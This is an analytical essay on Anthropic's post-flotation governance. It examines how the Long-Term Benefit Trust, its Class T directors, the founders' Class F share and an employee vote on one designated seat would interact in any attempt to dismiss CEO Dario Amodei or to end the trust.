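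An invented example shows how much the empty seat matters. Suppose each Class T director has an 80% chance of voting for a dismissal, Razavi has a 50% chance, and they decide independently. With four Class T directors, the chance of at least four votes is 61%. With three, it is 26%, because all three and Razavi must vote for it. In practice, directors who hear the same evidence will tend to reach the same view. That would raise both figures, but the gap would remain large.

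Attendance could matter as much as persuasion. With six directors in office, three votes are enough if only four or five attend. The three Class T directors could dismiss Dario Amodei if he left the room because of his conflict of interest while his sister and Razavi stayed. He would do better to stay and vote, which Delaware law generally allows. If he, his sister and Razavi all stayed away, the Class T directors would be too few to hold a meeting.

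Under the earlier charter, as loops describes it, the chief executive breaks ties on the board, provided he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. It is unclear whether this rule still applied after the flotation. It would make little difference to a vote on dismissing Amodei, because he would have a conflict and a tied motion fails anyway. But it could matter a great deal in earlier votes. If the board split three to three over delaying a risky model, Amodei could break the tie in favour of release.

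Keeping the plan secret would be harder than it was at OpenAI in 2023, when four directors could act without a meeting. Anthropic's Class T directors would need a meeting because they can't remove the other three directors. Even if they didn't announce the subject beforehand, the chief executive and his sister would be present when they raised it.

### The seat that employees can decide

The trust has less control over one of its four board seats than over the other three. When it nominates someone for this "designated" Class T seat, or removes the director who holds it without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to a vote of employees. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting on the October filing. According to Zinner, the final prospectus still requires additional approval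 for one of the four seats.

One protected seat is enough to leave the trust short of a majority. If all four Class T directors supported Amodei and the trustees wanted him gone, the trustees could replace three of the four, probably by signing a document, since the trust is the only Class T stockholder. The three new directors would vote for a dismissal and lose four to three. To get a fourth vote, the trustees would have to replace the designated director, and the committee on which Amodei's sister sits could put that replacement to the staff.

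If the designated seat is empty, the same thing could happen when the trustees try to fill it. Everyone at the company would soon guess the reason for the vote. Amodei could campaign for weeks before any director voted to dismiss him, and the trustees might have to disclose evidence they wanted to keep confidential.

A listed company must ordinarily have an independent nominating committee, which would exclude the company's president. KSL reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. The trust's majority therefore allows Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, to sit on the committee that can challenge the trust's choices.

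Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust. This is right in effect for a closely contested dismissal, since whoever controls the designated seat may control the majority, but it is too broad as a general claim. According to 凤凰网, employees vote only when the trust tries to change that seat and the committee objects. They can't remove a sitting director on their own initiative, and they have no vote on the other three seats or on the dismissal itself. The founders have no formal part in the process as stockholders, although Daniela Amodei has one as a committee member.

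Employees' votes may also affect what happens after a dismissal. Anthropic's directors presumably face election every year while Class F exists, because the three-year terms begin only after it lapses. If renominating the designated director counts as a nomination, the committee could ask employees to reject that director within a year of the dismissal. The board could then be split three to three, which would let Amodei's allies block the appointment of a permanent successor but would not by itself reinstate him.

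Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. 凤凰网 observes that Anthropic seems to have written into its rules the kind of employee power that brought Altman back. Unlike OpenAI's open letter, a vote doesn't require anyone to threaten to resign, so employees who would never leave over a chief executive can still vote to protect one. If the ballot is secret, employees who distrust the chief executive can also vote against them without colleagues or managers finding out. About one in ten Anthropic employees signed the summer's call for tools to slow AI development, a much larger share than at OpenAI, so the trustees would not necessarily lose.

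### A dismissed founder on the board

Dario Amodei would remain a director after a vote to dismiss him as chief executive. His seat is filled by the general vote, so neither the trustees nor the Class T directors could take it from him. He could attend the next meeting, read the board's papers and vote on his successor. The majority could give sensitive matters to a committee that excluded him, but he would still sit on the board to which the new chief executive reported.

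Amodei would need the support of most of the founders to keep his seat at later elections. Popular AI names the other six as Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If he could still vote with them after his dismissal, he would need three of their votes. If only founders who still worked at Anthropic could vote, he would need four, because three would be a tie.

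If the founders split evenly, the Class F share would follow the Class A vote, giving public stockholders an unusual chance to decide, in effect, whether the dismissed chief executive stayed on the board. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company but would still have no say through their shares, because their stock is almost entirely Class N.

The founders could also threaten to leave in protest. But if leaving Anthropic also meant leaving the company that holds the Class F share, a walkout by five of them would, after 90 days, end the founders' power to choose three directors. The trust would keep its four. Founders who wanted Amodei back might do better to stay and keep voting.

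The majority that dismissed Amodei would be most fragile if it had depended on Razavi. Suppose three Class T directors and Razavi vote him out while the fourth Class T seat is empty. If the founders then replace Razavi with an ally, the board is tied three to three. If one of the Class T directors also changes sides, the board could reinstate Amodei by four votes to two. If all four Class T directors had voted to dismiss him, the founders could replace Razavi without affecting the majority. Trustees who expect a dispute therefore have good reason to fill their vacant seat first.

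### Who can change or end the trust

Stockholders cannot easily amend the charter to take away the trust's seats. Under Delaware law, the directors must approve an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and a class of stockholders also votes separately if the change would harm its special rights. The trust is the only Class T stockholder, so it would have a veto over most attempts to weaken its share. The charter that loops analysed in October also required the trust's consent, along with large majorities of several other classes, before Class T stock could become ordinary stock.

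The trust's own agreement may be less secure. When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed sufficiently large majorities of stockholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued from the information then public that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Since loops found no such override in the charter, it was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Anthropic also had not published a separate voting agreement, to which the trust appeared to be a party and which might limit how the trust chooses directors.

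凤凰网 reports that, according to the October filing, the trust will continue after the founders' control ends until either 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it or the trust chooses to withdraw with the board's approval. It is less clear whether stockholders could hold that vote while the founders still have their Class F share.

An 85% vote would be hard to win for anyone trying to reverse a dismissal. Lichtenberg reports that each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together that is very roughly a seventh of the class, so if the founders wanted to keep the trust, the holders of nearly all other Class A shares would have to vote against it. Even if the founders wanted to end it, they would need the support of most outside investors. Many index funds and small stockholders don't vote, which makes 85% harder to reach if the rule counts all shares and not only those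 cast. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so their share of the vote should shrink.

Anthropic has planned for the possibility that the trust's share disappears or passes to someone else. KSL reports that the company's rules would then still require directors to follow its public benefit purpose. But the people whose job was to choose directors who take that duty seriously would no longer be in place.

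### How much the trustees could really do

Critics have good evidence that the trust has used its powers slowly. Its first appointee, Kreps, joined the board in 2024, about a year after Anthropic announced the trust. The trust gained the right to elect four directors in February 2026 and appointed Narasimhan in April. Kreps left on May 22, so the trust appears to have had four directors for little more than five weeks before losing its working majority, which it had not regained by late October. Trustees preparing for a serious dispute would be unlikely to leave the deciding seat empty for five months, although finding a well-qualified director without a conflict of interest takes time, especially at a company that does business with most of the technology industry.

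The founders' influence over the trust is harder to measure. By October 2026, Shah was the only one of the five trustees Anthropic originally chose who was still in office, so the founders had not directly selected most of the trustees. But the later trustees' selection still traces back to the founders, and they may share the founders' outlook. The trustees also advise the executives they might want to remove, which could build trust between the two groups or make the trustees reluctant to remove them.

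Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' careers support him. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but the four serving in October are best known for work in global health, security, economics and physics. Paul Christiano, now a director of the OpenAI Foundation, was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024. Trustees can recognise that an executive has lied about a model without knowing how to train one. Judging whether a model is too dangerous to release takes more technical knowledge, and trustees without technical advisers might defer to the company.

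The case for the trust rests mostly on its independence. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it designed the arrangement to insulate trustees from financial interest in the company. A fall in Anthropic's share price would not make the trustees poorer, whereas OpenAI's Foundation has most of its wealth in the company it oversees. Investors can't vote the trustees out. In its filing, quoted by Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns Class A stockholders that they generally won't be able to affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

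Jesse Fried, a law professor who has criticised mission guardians at other companies, sees such insulation as part of the problem. He told Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's independent directors could harm its owner, Unilever, and "couldn't easily be removed", and called the structure ill-considered. Anthropic's rules partly answer this objection, because trustees must work through directors with duties to stockholders, and employees can sometimes block a change to the designated seat. These checks would restrain reckless trustees, but they could also stop well-informed ones.

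No public report describes the trust removing a director or any Anthropic director proposing to dismiss Amodei. The trust's power to force a dismissal is therefore untested. Its appointments show that it can choose directors when the company has no objection, but they are little evidence of whether it could choose directors the founders opposed.

The grounds for a dismissal would affect its chances. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says in the filing that it will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't use AI to speed up its own research. A majority of a company's directors must sign such a filing. Directors who had signed it would find it awkward to dismiss Amodei for following that strategy. They could much more easily justify dismissing him for hiding a failed test from them, because they would not have endorsed that to investors.

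Kahn expected the flotation to put more pressure on Anthropic's governance. Investors can now judge a dismissal within minutes, and employees can watch the value of their shares fall. But the flotation also gave the board money to withstand a crisis. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October, and Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion more from the share sales. About $70.7 billion of its commitments, mostly for computing, falls due in the 12 months from the end of September. With that much cash, Anthropic could pay its suppliers for a year without raising more money, if customers kept paying and most of the staff kept working. By contrast, OpenAI's directors in 2023 were waiting for instalments from Microsoft.
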